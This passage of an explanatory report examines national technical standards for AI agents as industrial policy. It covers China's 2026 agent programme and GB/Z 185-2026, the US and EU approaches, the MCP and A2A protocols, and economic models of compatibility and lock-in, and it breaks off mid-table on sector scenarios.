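# National technical standards for AI agents as industrial policy, and what they do for control and international influence

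## What is a technical standard, and how can a state use one?

A technical standard is a written specification that makers can follow when creating a product, service or process, and that others can use to check the result. Standards set paper sizes and plug shapes, for example. Governments have long used standards to protect the public and make trade easier. Some now use them to shape the market for AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by acting through software tools or devices with limited step-by-step direction.

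China has gone furthest in using national standards for AI agents as industrial policy, which is deliberate state action to change which industries, firms or technologies a country develops. Its 2026 programme combines a policy document on agents, a seven-part series on how agents identify, find and work with one another (GB/Z 185-2026), rules for particular sectors, and work in international bodies. The promised benefits are that standards will help users and regulators keep agents under control, and that a country that writes them early will influence the rules other countries adopt. The United States leaves most of the writing to industry, and the European Union ties standards to its AI law. To judge any of these approaches, readers need to know what a standard can specify, who writes it, and what makes anyone follow it.

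### What an AI agent is

Suppose someone asks an AI system to move a dental appointment to next week. A plain chatbot drafts a message and suggests calling the clinic. An agent opens the calendar, queries the clinic's booking system, picks a free slot, confirms it and changes the calendar entry.

The Chinese government's definition is close to this. The Implementation Opinions, a policy document that three state bodies issued on 8 May 2026, cover systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Chinese vocabulary is less settled. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explains that some writers use *daili*, a proxy who acts on another's behalf, while others use *zhinengti*, an "intelligent entity", which emphasizes the system's independence. The Implementation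 Opinions use *zhinengti* in their title, but a 2025 standard from a government think tank used *zhineng daili*, so searching Chinese documents for only one term will miss some relevant ones.

### What a standard can specify

Four kinds of standard matter most for agents: interface, safety, quality and management standards.

An interface standard specifies how two things connect. In February 1904, fire crews came from as far away as New York to help fight a fire in Baltimore, but many could do nothing because their hose couplings did not fit the city's hydrants. The fire burned for more than thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings, as Breitenberg (2009) recounts in *The ABC's of Standards Activities*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A common coupling would have let those crews pump water, but it would not have made their hoses stronger or the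 crews more skilled. Similarly, a shared message format lets two AI agents exchange requests but does not ensure that the requests are sensible.

A safety standard sets requirements meant to prevent harm. According to the industry body CCSA (2026), China's national standard for metro platform screen doors covers the doors' resistance to wind pressure, their fatigue life and how sensitively they detect obstacles.

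A quality standard sets how well a product must do its job, usually with a test. Its requirements can specify either performance or design. In Breitenberg's example of a water pipe, a performance requirement gives the pressure the pipe must withstand, and a design requirement gives the gauge of copper. Performance requirements leave more room for new technology, but they are harder to write and check. For an agent, "stops within one second of an order to stop, whatever it is doing" would be a performance requirement, and "carries an identity number in this format" a design requirement. An inspector can check the number in a moment, but checking the stop means testing the agent in many situations.

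A management standard applies to an organisation and its procedures, so a company can pass an audit of its risk procedures and still sell a faulty agent. China's 2024 guide to AI standards, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), includes in this category the people and organisations involved across an AI system's life cycle. Many standards combine several of these kinds in one document.

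### Committees, markets and dominant players

Firms face a bargaining problem when they choose compatibility standards, which let products work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models this as a game between two firms that favour different designs. If they adopt different designs, each earns B. If they adopt the same design, each earns C, and the firm whose design they chose earns an extra D. When C is larger than B, both firms do better with either common design than with none. The larger D is, the harder they fight over which design to adopt.

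The gap between C and B comes largely from network effects, the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use compatible products. D can come from patents, a head start in building the product, or customers already using the firm's older equipment.

One way to arrive at a standard is a market race, in which rival sponsors compete for early buyers until one design becomes the norm. Races are quick when they work, but cautious buyers may wait for a winner. Such waiting seems to have held back sales of 56K modems, which came in two incompatible designs until the industry adopted a compromise that drew on both.

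The other usual way to set a standard is by committee, where members of a standards body compare designs and negotiate until a large majority agrees. Farrell and Simcoe conclude that committees reach a common standard more often than markets do, but more slowly, though they admit the systematic evidence is thin.

Sometimes a powerful company or regulator imposes a standard. AT&T long dictated what could connect to the American telephone network, and the US communications regulator coordinated the switch from analogue to digital television. In other cases nobody agrees on a standard, and people use converters or join several systems at once, as shops do when they accept cards from several payment networks.

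Government is one of the players that can impose a standard. Farrell and Simcoe regard this as fairly uncontroversial when the gains from coordination are large and little further innovation is expected, as with which side of the road to drive on. In highly technical fields, they warn that officials may lack expertise, regulators may be captured by the firms they oversee, and whatever the state has backed may become locked in.

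### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Most standards are formally voluntary. NIST explains that even an international standard has no legal status unless a regulator requires people to conform to it. But several things can make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice.

The simplest way for a state to use a technical standard is to make it law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private body, first issued its boiler code in 1914 as a voluntary document, and legislators later made it compulsory. By 2009, Breitenberg reports, 49 US states had adopted it in whole or in part, along with every Canadian province.

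A government can use procurement to spread a standard without legislation. If it buys only conforming products, suppliers have a reason to conform, and they will rarely build a second version for other customers. A large private buyer can have the same effect. Walmart, for example, helped settle the specification for radio-frequency identification tags by committing to one.

Certification can make meeting a standard a condition of entering a market. Conformity assessment is the general term for the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether something meets a standard. Once retailers, hospitals or app stores require a certificate, a firm without one can't do business with them, even if the law allows its product. Insurers can add to the pressure by refusing cover, or charging more for it, when a firm ignores the accepted standard. Fear of lawsuits can also add pressure, and Breitenberg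 gives it as one reason why buyers of medical products insist on voluntary standards.

A state can use most of these methods at once. It passes laws, buys goods and services, and can decide whose test certificates count. In some countries it also owns the banks, hospitals and telephone companies that will be the first large users of agents. The word "voluntary" on a standard's cover is therefore weak evidence of its effect, and it is more useful to know who will ask for compliance.

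### The levels of the Chinese system

*The Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) has governed China's standards system since January 2018. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, runs the system nationally, and ministries handle standards in their own fields. The letter codes below come from *PRC Standards System* (Standards Portal).

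| Level | Code | Who sets it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | Ministries draft; the State Council approves or delegates approval | Nobody may make, sell, import or provide what fails it |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | SAC, with a technical committee | Voluntary; the state encourages use |
| National guiding technical document | GB/Z | SAC, with a technical committee | Reference only |
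| Sector ("industry") standard | Two letters, such as YD for telecommunications | The ministry for that sector | Recommended |
| Local standard | DB and a regional number | Provincial and some city authorities | Recommended |
| Association standard | T | Industry associations and alliances | Voluntary |
| Company standard | Q | The company | Voluntary until the company announces it |

The last row shows another way a voluntary standard can become binding. A company must announce which standards it follows, and its products must then meet them. If they do not, the company bears civil liability, even if the standard was only recommended.

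The law also has an explicit industrial purpose. It commits the state to supporting association and company standards that use China's "independent innovation" technologies in strategic industries, and to promoting Chinese participation in international standard-setting. Another article forbids using standards to exclude competitors.

GB/Z guiding documents are the rank that matters most here, because GB/Z 185-2026 is one. They exist for technology too immature for a full national standard. SAC revised the rules for them in April 2025, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, has summarised the changes. A guiding document needs a simple majority of votes, while a full national standard needs two-thirds, with no more than a quarter against. Drafters of a guiding document have 12 months, compared with 18 for a recommended standard, and the public has at least 30 days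 to comment, compared with at least 60. The cover carries a publication date but no implementation date, because nobody has to implement the document.

A guiding document of the "normative" type, which gives specifications rather than collected data and case studies, can later become a full national standard. A government that wants to move quickly can therefore publish a national design for industry within a year and decide later how binding to make it, but this process is a weaker test of whether the people who will have to build to the design agree on it.

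### The American and European models

In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards. Breitenberg counted more than 600 such organisations in 2009, with about 50,000 voluntary standards, though about 19 of them produced the great majority. The federal government takes part as one interested party among many, and NIST's current programme on agents follows that pattern. The European Union's system falls between the American and Chinese ones. Its laws set broad requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the technical detail. A standard they adopt at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A firm may prove compliance some other way, but that usually takes more work and carries more risk.

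### The international bodies and who votes in them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most fields, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee, JTC 1, covers information technology, including AI. The members of both organizations are national bodies, and each country has one vote. ISO approves a draft if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. China's member, SAC, is a government agency, while the American member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit. A country's vote can therefore represent state policy or industry preference, depending on the body that casts it.

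The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies can join, propose texts and help draft them, but member states hold the votes and have the final say.

Other bodies set the internet's standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the protocols that carry internet traffic. It has no national members, and anyone may take part as an individual. It holds no formal votes, so a working group's chair judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains web standards. Its members are usually companies, universities or public bodies, and each has one vote.

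A government that wants to get an agent standard through the ITU can lobby other governments. At the IETF, it has to send engineers who can win a technical argument, and it helps a good deal if someone has already implemented the standard. The choice of forum matters partly because World Trade Organization rules give international standards extra weight.

### MCP and A2A

The two best-known agent protocols came from American companies. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and Google and its partners launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025, as IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* records.

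The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for every new data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. With ten applications and a hundred sources, that could mean a thousand connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each source needs only one connector, or 110 in all. The owner of a calendar or database sets up an MCP server that lists what it offers and what inputs it needs, and any application that supports MCP can call it.

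A2A connects agents to each other. An operator publishes an "agent card" that lists an agent's skills and how to contact it, and other agents read the card and send that agent work. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* uses a car repair shop to show how the two protocols fit together. A customer's agent describes a rattling noise to the shop's agent over A2A. The shop's mechanic agent runs the diagnostic scanner over MCP, because the scanner is a tool with fixed inputs and outputs. The mechanic agent then asks a supplier's agent for a part over A2A, because that exchange may turn into a negotiation.

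Both protocols began as designs published by individual companies, not in ISO, the ITU or a national standards body. Other firms adopted each design, and a neutral organisation then took over its governance. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. A2A joined in August 2026 with the support of more than 150 organisations, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

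Agent protocols are still changing. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 dropped the sessions that earlier versions used to link one request to the next, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this a break with the earlier standard. Farrell and Simcoe thought government standards were least risky when the technology was settled, and agent protocols are still some way from that.

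### Patents inside standards

A standard-essential patent covers something a product must use to meet the standard. Such a patent becomes far more valuable once the standard is adopted. Suppose a patented method saves phone makers ten cents a phone over the next best method. While the standards committee is still choosing, no maker would pay more than ten cents a phone for it. Once the standard requires the method and factories have produced a hundred million phones, the owner can demand much more because the makers can no longer switch.

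Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking members to disclose such patents and to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, known as FRAND (or RAND in American usage). The royalty is meant to reflect what the invention adds over the next best alternative, excluding the cost of abandoning the standard. Farrell and Simcoe point out that "reasonable" is hard to enforce and that the promise does not bind a patent owner who never joined the body. Patent owners and product makers also go to court over disclosed patents unusually often.

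Some standards bodies avoid arguments over royalties by requiring free licences. A2A similarly uses an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, under which each contributor grants users the patent rights needed to use that contribution. Where royalties apply, a country whose firms own many essential patents earns money each time a foreign manufacturer builds to the standard. This gives countries whose firms own few of those patents a reason to want their own standard.

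## Why do governments want standards for AI agents?

Royalties give a government one reason to want its own agent standard, but officials seldom mention them first. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave other reasons in *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!*, published in July 2026. It said that agents from different vendors had no common way to identify themselves, describe their abilities, find each other or call tools, which made them expensive to connect and hard to trust. It also held that neither of two existing protocols, MCP and A2A, had won general agreement, and that they did not fully meet industry's needs. Other official Chinese texts add faster adoption, less reliance on foreign technology and a say in international rules. Some of these arguments could be right even if others are wrong.

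### Fewer adapters

Any common interface saves work in the same way MCP does. If 20 agent platforms each need to use 50 tools, connecting every pair separately takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 adapters. With a common interface, each platform and each tool implements it once, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70 implementations. If each adapter or implementation costs $5,000, the total cost falls from $5 million to $350,000.

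This calculation overstates the standard's benefit a little, because nobody wants every pair. If users need only 150 of the 1,000 connections, the saving shrinks to 80 pieces of work. A general interface also takes more effort to implement than a one-off adapter. The standard still saves work if one implementation takes less effort than about 14 adapters when all 1,000 connections are needed, or about two when only 150 are.

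A bigger problem for a government is that the saving comes from having a common interface, whoever wrote it. If every platform and tool supports both MCP and a national interface, that takes 140 implementations. The first common interface saves 930 implementations, and the second adds back 70 unless it replaces the first or someone builds a good converter. The ministry's cost argument therefore depends heavily on its claim that no consensus exists.

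A long list of agent protocols overstates the number of rivals for any one job, since a protocol for finding agents doesn't compete with one for calling tools. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists many protocols besides MCP and A2A, including three abbreviated ACP, and quotes an analyst who calls this a "land grab". *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less direct duplication between those two bodies than one might expect, because groups with "AI" in their descriptions are often working on different problems.

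AI may also make adapters too cheap to worry about. Standards Law's *Crystal Ball* asks what an application-level interface standard adds if an AI system can read an interface, then write, test and repair the adapter. At $50 each, all 1,000 adapters would cost $50,000, too little to justify a national programme. But the chapter also warns about the security risks of cheap connections. A developer who used AI to work out his robot vacuum's undocumented interface, so that he could drive it with a game controller, found a flaw that gave him access to the cameras and sensors of 25,000 vacuums. The chapter predicts that standards about liability, rights and acceptable risk will outlast standards about interfaces, but notes that its predictions may age badly.

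### What buyers expect

China's State Council wants adoption of new-generation devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). A standard could speed up adoption by changing what buyers expect.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the classic model of this effect. Where there are network effects, buyers have to choose before they know how big each network will be. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and that seller does dominate.

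Their formulas are simple enough to try with made-up numbers. Take two agent platforms with no production costs. A platform's price is 6, plus the value buyers put on the network they expect it to have, minus the total sales of both platforms. Let networks of 0, 4, 8 and 12 million users be worth 0, 6, 10 and 12 to each buyer. In this model a platform earns most when its sales (in millions) equal its price, so its profit is its sales squared. These outcomes are all consistent with what buyers expected:

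| Situation | Sales | Profits | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, buyers expect equal networks | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect one to dominate | 8 and 0 | 64 and 0 | 32 | 96 |
| Compatible | 6 and 6 | 36 and 36 | 72 | 144 |

The first two rows have the same products and costs, and differ only in what buyers believed. A government can change those beliefs by announcing early which design it will buy.

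The table also shows why a dominant firm might resist a common standard. Compatibility raises the total gain from 96 to 144 but cuts the dominant firm's profit from 64 to 36. More generally, Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when society would lose. Something similar probably applies to countries, so one whose firms have few users abroad has more reason to press for open connections. Large American companies, however, gave away the agent standards MCP and A2A, perhaps because they expect to make their money on models and cloud services.

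A common interface doesn't make an agent useful, and it won't bring in customers if they are holding back because agents make mistakes. The ministry gives no figure for how much adoption it expects the standard to add.

### Three kinds of control

Chinese official texts on agents repeatedly use the phrase *anquan kekong* ("secure and controllable"), which can refer to three kinds of control. Users control an agent if they can limit, watch, stop and correct it. A state controls the agents in its market if a regulator can identify an agent, trace whoever runs it and have it withdrawn. A country controls its technology if it can keep running and changing a system after a foreign supplier pulls out.

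An agent can provide one kind of control without another. For example, an American agent with a reliable stop button gives its Chinese user control but leaves China dependent on an American company. Similarly, a Chinese agent that reports every action to a regulator may still fail to follow its user's instructions.

National independence is the oldest of the three concerns. In a 2006 plan, China's State Council warned that in areas vital to the economy and national security "real core technologies cannot be bought" (quoted in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*). Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) reports that Xi Jinping argued China should adopt only "controllable" foreign technology. Leaders at the industry ministry said that foreign networks tended not to be controllable, so China had to build "independent and controllable" ones.

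A recommended national standard for evaluating information technology products, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), defined the idea from the customer's side, as three rights held against the supplier:

- *Data control*: the supplier does not take the user's data without permission.
- *Product control*: the supplier does not operate the user's product over the network without permission.
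- *Product selection*: the supplier does not exploit the user's dependence, for example by forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply.

Evaluators also score how reliably the supplier can keep providing the product. A foreign firm could score badly because of its own government's export controls, even if it treats its customers well, so a test of user control can become a test of national independence. The US government still objects to such policies, and its 2026 report on intellectual property lists China's "secure and controllable" rules among its concerns, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

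In all of these cases the threat was a supplier or a foreign state, but with AI the system itself became a threat too. China Daily reported in 2025 that a revised Chinese AI safety framework called for ultimate human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor, said this meant guarding against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

The 2026 policy on agents includes all three kinds of control. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users keep the final say over what their agents do, regulators can require testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, and the government supports domestic technology. English versions hide some of the ambiguity of the word *anquan*, which CSET's translators note covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm. The Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026) uses "safe and controllable" where others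 use "secure".

The ambiguity matters because people can mistake progress on one kind of control for progress on another. An agent identity code, a unique number that a registration service assigns to one agent, helps a regulator trace that agent but gives the user no new way to stop it. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think people can restrain agents with computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. If they are right, much of the user's protection depends on limits that the operator sets, and a shared protocol contributes less.

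### Independence and influence

China's dependence on foreign agent protocols is limited because MCP and A2A are open source, so a Chinese company can copy and change them without paying a royalty. Chinese companies can also help run them. Geopolitechs notes that Huawei and Lenovo have joined the industry body that oversees agent standards at the Linux Foundation. The US government could restrict that cooperation, but the published specifications would remain available. Losing access to chips or models would hurt far more, and an interface standard can't replace either.

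The independence argument is stronger for services built around a protocol than for the protocol itself. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services are easy to find, or findable at all. If a country relied on a foreign registry, the registry's owner could bias its results or switch it off. That is a decent reason to want a domestic registry, but a domestic registry doesn't need a domestic message format.

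Beijing seems to regard the whole field as strategic. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reads an order to unwind one transaction as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as a sensitive industry. However, Ding (2025), in *U.S.-China economic interdependence has not declined — it has standardized!*, argues that standards still tie the U.S. and Chinese economies together, contrary to the common view that the two are well on the way to decoupling. If Ding is right, rival agent standards would break links that both countries now use.

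Writing a standard can give a government influence abroad, because the writer chooses the defaults. If other countries adopt a message format that assumes a central registry, they get the registry too. The home country's firms also get a head start, because their products already fit the standard. Geopolitechs interprets China's stated aim of helping to set international standards as a sign that China does not want merely to follow standards written elsewhere, particularly in the United States.

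But every large government can reason this way, and they can't all succeed. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, where systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, where the rules of different countries overlap. It describes companies that already can't tell which frameworks and standards to follow. Several national agent standards, each written partly to gain influence, would make both kinds of interoperability harder to achieve.

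### When both firms choose the worse protocol

The best economic argument for a government role is that firms can get stuck. In the game that Farrell and Simcoe describe, two firms disagree about which design to adopt. Suppose instead that both firms agree that a new protocol is better than the old one. Each cell gives Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's:

| | Firm 2 uses New | Firm 2 uses Old |
|---|---|---|
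| **Firm 1 uses New** | 10, 10 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 uses Old** | 5, 0 | 6, 6 |

Old already has tools and users, so a firm that uses it alone still earns 5, while a firm that uses New alone earns nothing. If both firms start on Old, each earns 6 and would drop to 0 by switching first. So both stay, although each would earn 10 if both switched to New.

If Firm 1 thinks Firm 2 will move with probability p, New is worth 10p to Firm 1 and Old is worth 5p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − p. New is worth more only when p is above 6/11, so Firm 1 will move only if it is about 55% sure that Firm 2 will too.

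Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this kind of resistance to switching "excess inertia". When a market switches gradually, the first users to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum", where a market switches too readily because those who switch ignore the losses of the users they leave behind.

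A government could get both firms to move to New by guaranteeing a payoff of 7 to any firm that moves alone. New is then better whatever the other firm does (7 against 6 if the other stays, 10 against 5 if it moves), so both move and the government never has to pay. Two firms could also simply agree to move together, so the guarantee is more useful when there are thousands of firms and no committee that can speak for them.

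This all assumes that officials know which protocol is better. Suppose New is untested, with probability q of being worth 10 to each firm and otherwise worth 3. Forcing both firms to switch gives an expected total of 20q + 6(1 − q), against 12 if neither switches, so the government should act when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. But perhaps the firms would switch on their own half the time when New is better, and never when it is worse. Leaving them alone then gives an expected total of 12 + 4q, and the government should act only when q is above 60%.

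A national government can also choose the right protocol and still make things worse, because it may have authority over only one of the firms. If Firm 1 is Chinese and Firm 2 is American, an order from Beijing moves only Firm 1 to New, and the total payoff falls from 12 to 5. A large home market reduces the loss, since other Chinese firms will also use New. Officials may also prefer a protocol with a lower total payoff if their own firms have patents or a head start in it.

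### Too early or too late

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) shows how early choices can trap a market in a technology that is worse in the long run. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer compares the two, picks A, and makes A more attractive to the next. Nobody tries B, even though after fifty adoptions it would have been worth 19, compared with 15 for A.

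A government that sets a standard early sees the 10 and the 4, and will probably choose A as well. Waiting is of limited help because officials learn about A, which people are using, but little about B. Meanwhile, A's users build up equipment and habits that make switching expensive. Paul David, whose *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) used the keyboard as an example of lock-in, later called governments in this position "blind giants" because they have the most power over a technology's path when they know least about where it should go.

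Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets get trapped so easily. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that there was only poor evidence for a keyboard better than QWERTY. They have also argued that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that network effects cause. In Arthur's example, someone who owned B could pay the first ten users 6 each and the next ten 3 each. B would catch up with A for a little over 90 in all, and the owner could earn the money back from later users. This works less well for an open protocol because nobody can charge those later users, although a large company may still pay to launch one that helps it sell something else.

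Agent protocols are at the stage where the blind giant problem is worst, when governments have the most influence over a technology but know the least about it. MCP dropped its sessions in July 2026, so a national standard that had copied them that spring would have been out of date by August. China has responded by issuing guidance first and making it binding later. According to *The Agent's Architecture* (Ma, 2026), the seven parts of its standard were issued as guidance to leave room for several technical paths, and the identity-code part is due to become mandatory. *China Moves to Standardize AI Agents* (Ma, 2026) adds that Beijing is trying to define this layer before large-scale procurement begins.

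It seems reasonable to standardize an identity number first, since it depends less on how agents work than a message format does. The risk is that state buyers will start asking for all seven parts, which would bring systems that follow the guidance into use while it is still officially optional.

### The case for leaving agents to the market

Companies that build and buy agents bear the consequences of a bad interface themselves, and they can replace it in months. They have already produced MCP and A2A and handed both to a neutral foundation. The US government's agent initiative, led by a centre at NIST, also aims for voluntary, consensus-based standards, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Companies can also adopt some safeguards on their own, without waiting for a national protocol, including four that Hogan Lovells'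 *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) lists for agents: fewer privileges, controlled access to tools, logging, and human approval for riskier actions.

Customers pay for safety that protects them, but agents can also hurt other people. Suppose a traceable record of what an agent does costs €1 a month. It saves the agent's user €0.40 in expected losses and saves strangers €3, mostly by making fraud easier to trace. The record is well worth keeping, but a user who considers only their own costs and savings will turn it down.

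Traceability also has a network effect. If a registry covers only a tenth of all agents, an unknown agent's absence from it proves almost nothing. People who use agents for fraud are also the least likely to register them. Voluntary guidance, Chinese or American, does little about either problem, which is an argument for mandatory registration.

Liability law could make operators pay the €3 and let them decide how to avoid it, as defenders of the market might argue, but only if victims can find the operator to sue. Common identifiers and log formats make operators easier to trace, so they have the strongest claim to state backing of anything in an agent standard. The claim is much weaker for message formats and tool calls, because the firms that choose badly bear most of the losses themselves.

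A serious objection even to identifiers is that a registry that lets a court find a fraudster can also let a state track ordinary people through the agents they use. China's policy document, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls for agents to comply with "mainstream societal values" as well as the law. Whether the registry is worth having depends a good deal on who may search it and whether a court can stop them.

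## How does China combine technical, standards, sector and international work on agents?

China's Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026 contain 38 numbered measures on AI agents. Three bodies issued them jointly: the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC); the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The measures fall under four headings, which Xinhua summarises as development foundations, safety and security, applications, and an innovation ecosystem.

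These headings separate measures that belong together. For example, developer toolchains are under "foundations", while the open-source projects that would produce many of those tools are under "ecosystem". This section instead groups the measures by type of work into four tracks: technical development, standards, sector rules and international activity. This grouping is an interpretation of the document, and the three bodies do not use it.

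### From the 2024 guide to the 2026 standard

The programme began well before the Opinions. In 2024 MIIT, CAC and two other bodies published the guide to AI standards that CSET later translated. The guide listed agents among the technologies that needed standards. Its targets for 2026 were to create more than 50 new national and sector standards and to help draft more than 20 international ones.

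Work on a protocol followed in July 2025. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which works under MIIT, launched a joint initiative on agent protocols with more than 80 companies, universities and other organisations. In December a first group of 27, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, won approval to try the protocol out, according to Ma Aiping (2026), in *Eight National Standards on Agent Interconnection Officially Released*. (The regulator counts seven.)

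In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its plan for spreading AI through the economy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The Implementation Opinions apply that plan to agents and include an instruction to promote standards "such as the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP)", in Sinocism's bilingual text. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approved the series that sets out AIP, GB/Z 185-2026, on 22 May 2026, two weeks after the Opinions, according to *Seven National Standards from the Market Regulator* (Fanchen Baitai Jian, 2026). The government apparently decided to promote the protocol before its text was final. SAC presented the series to the press on 26 June.

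CESI led the drafting under MIIT's direction. MIIT says more than 70 leading companies took part, while Ma Aiping counts just over 30 organisations. A second MIIT institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), works on networks for agents and led an industry convention in November 2026. CAC's main job is oversight, which it shares with each sector's regulator.

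### What the 70% target covers

The State Council's 2025 plan sets adoption targets that cover more than agents. In the Chinese text, the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals here are devices that people use directly, such as phones and computers.

Lin Yuchen (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, describes the target as 70% adoption of AI in six priority areas, while Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes it as 70% adoption of smart terminals and agents. Caixin's description is closer to the Chinese text, where the six areas appear in the same sentence as the target but in a separate clause about integrating AI with science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.

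The sentence doesn't specify what officials should count. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 720 own a phone with built-in AI and 150 use an agent every week. The town has passed the target if owning the phone is enough, but is far below it if people have to use an agent. Counting companies would produce a third result. Officials could use a grade from GB/Z 177-2026, China's guiding document for grading AI terminals, to decide which devices count as "new-generation". That would settle which devices qualify, but devices that nobody uses would still count.

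Local governments have copied the figure and raised it. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2025) aims to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027. Because the rate is loosely defined, a city can reach its target early by counting generously.

### The technical track

On the technical side, the three bodies want better general-purpose models, industry-specific models, and better datasets for training and running agents. They also want research on skills that agents need more than chatbots do, such as planning tasks, using tools, remembering over long periods and working in groups.

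They also want better toolchains, the software developers use to build, test, deploy and maintain agents. Some of the planned tools would detect an agent's abnormal behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from the damage. With good tools of this kind, an operator could halt an agent partway through a task, even without a national protocol. The document gives these tools only one sentence, but they may be its most useful part for operators' control of agents.

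The measure on open source is partly about independence. In Geopolitechs' translation, the three bodies ask developers to make agents compatible with open-source chips, operating systems and foundation models. Geopolitechs interprets this, along with other passages, as a push for technology that China controls itself. Open-source technology overlaps with domestic technology but isn't the same. A foreign government would find it hard to withdraw a chip design that anyone may use, but the chip still has to be made, and China's shortage is mainly in manufacturing.

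Technical work contributes to the standards because drafters can copy from systems already in use. Inspur, which sells business-management software, told Ma Aiping that it had turned its experience with agent architecture and security into clauses of the national series. That probably made the clauses more practical, but it may also have made them fit Inspur's products better than its rivals', the kind of advantage that leads firms to fight over standards.

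### The standards track

The three bodies plan a framework of agent standards covering key technologies, major products, data exchange, application scenarios, quality evaluation, security and certification. They want to start with basic interface standards for connecting agents to software tools, online services and hardware. GB/Z 185-2026 provides much of this first set in seven parts, which range from identity codes to tool calls.

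They also plan an "intelligent internet", a network on which agents find and deal with each other directly. Its central service would be a platform where developers register each agent's identity and abilities, and where others can look up who made it, how it is deployed, which protocols it uses and which compliance certificates it holds. The plan also includes research on payments between agents and on settling conflicts, such as two delivery agents booking the same loading bay. The network would use IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, which has enough addresses for every agent to have its own.

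Much of this is tentative. The three bodies will "explore" registration platforms and "study" the network's architecture. They don't say who would run a platform, whether there would be one or several, or whether a foreign developer could register.

At a Beijing conference in early July 2026, days after SAC presented the new series, officials acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. Han Xia, who helps lead an MIIT advisory committee, said that the technical architecture was unclear, networks needed upgrading, identifier and protocol standards were not yet unified, and security rules were incomplete. Zhu Yanran (2026) also quotes Wang Zhiqin, a vice-president of CAICT, in *The Agent Internet Moves from Concept to Reality* as saying that the technology, standards and business models were all still exploratory.

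### The sector track

The document lists 19 application scenarios in five groups. The last column of the table gives each measure's opening verb in Geopolitechs' translation.

| Group | Scenarios | Opening verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Research; product and software development | Develop (both) |
| Industry | Manufacturing; energy and resources; transport; agriculture; finance | Develop (all five) |
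| Consumption | Devices and apps; culture and tourism; commercial services | Promote, develop, enhance |
| Public welfare | Education; healthcare; employment services; information services | Explore (three), enhance (healthcare) |
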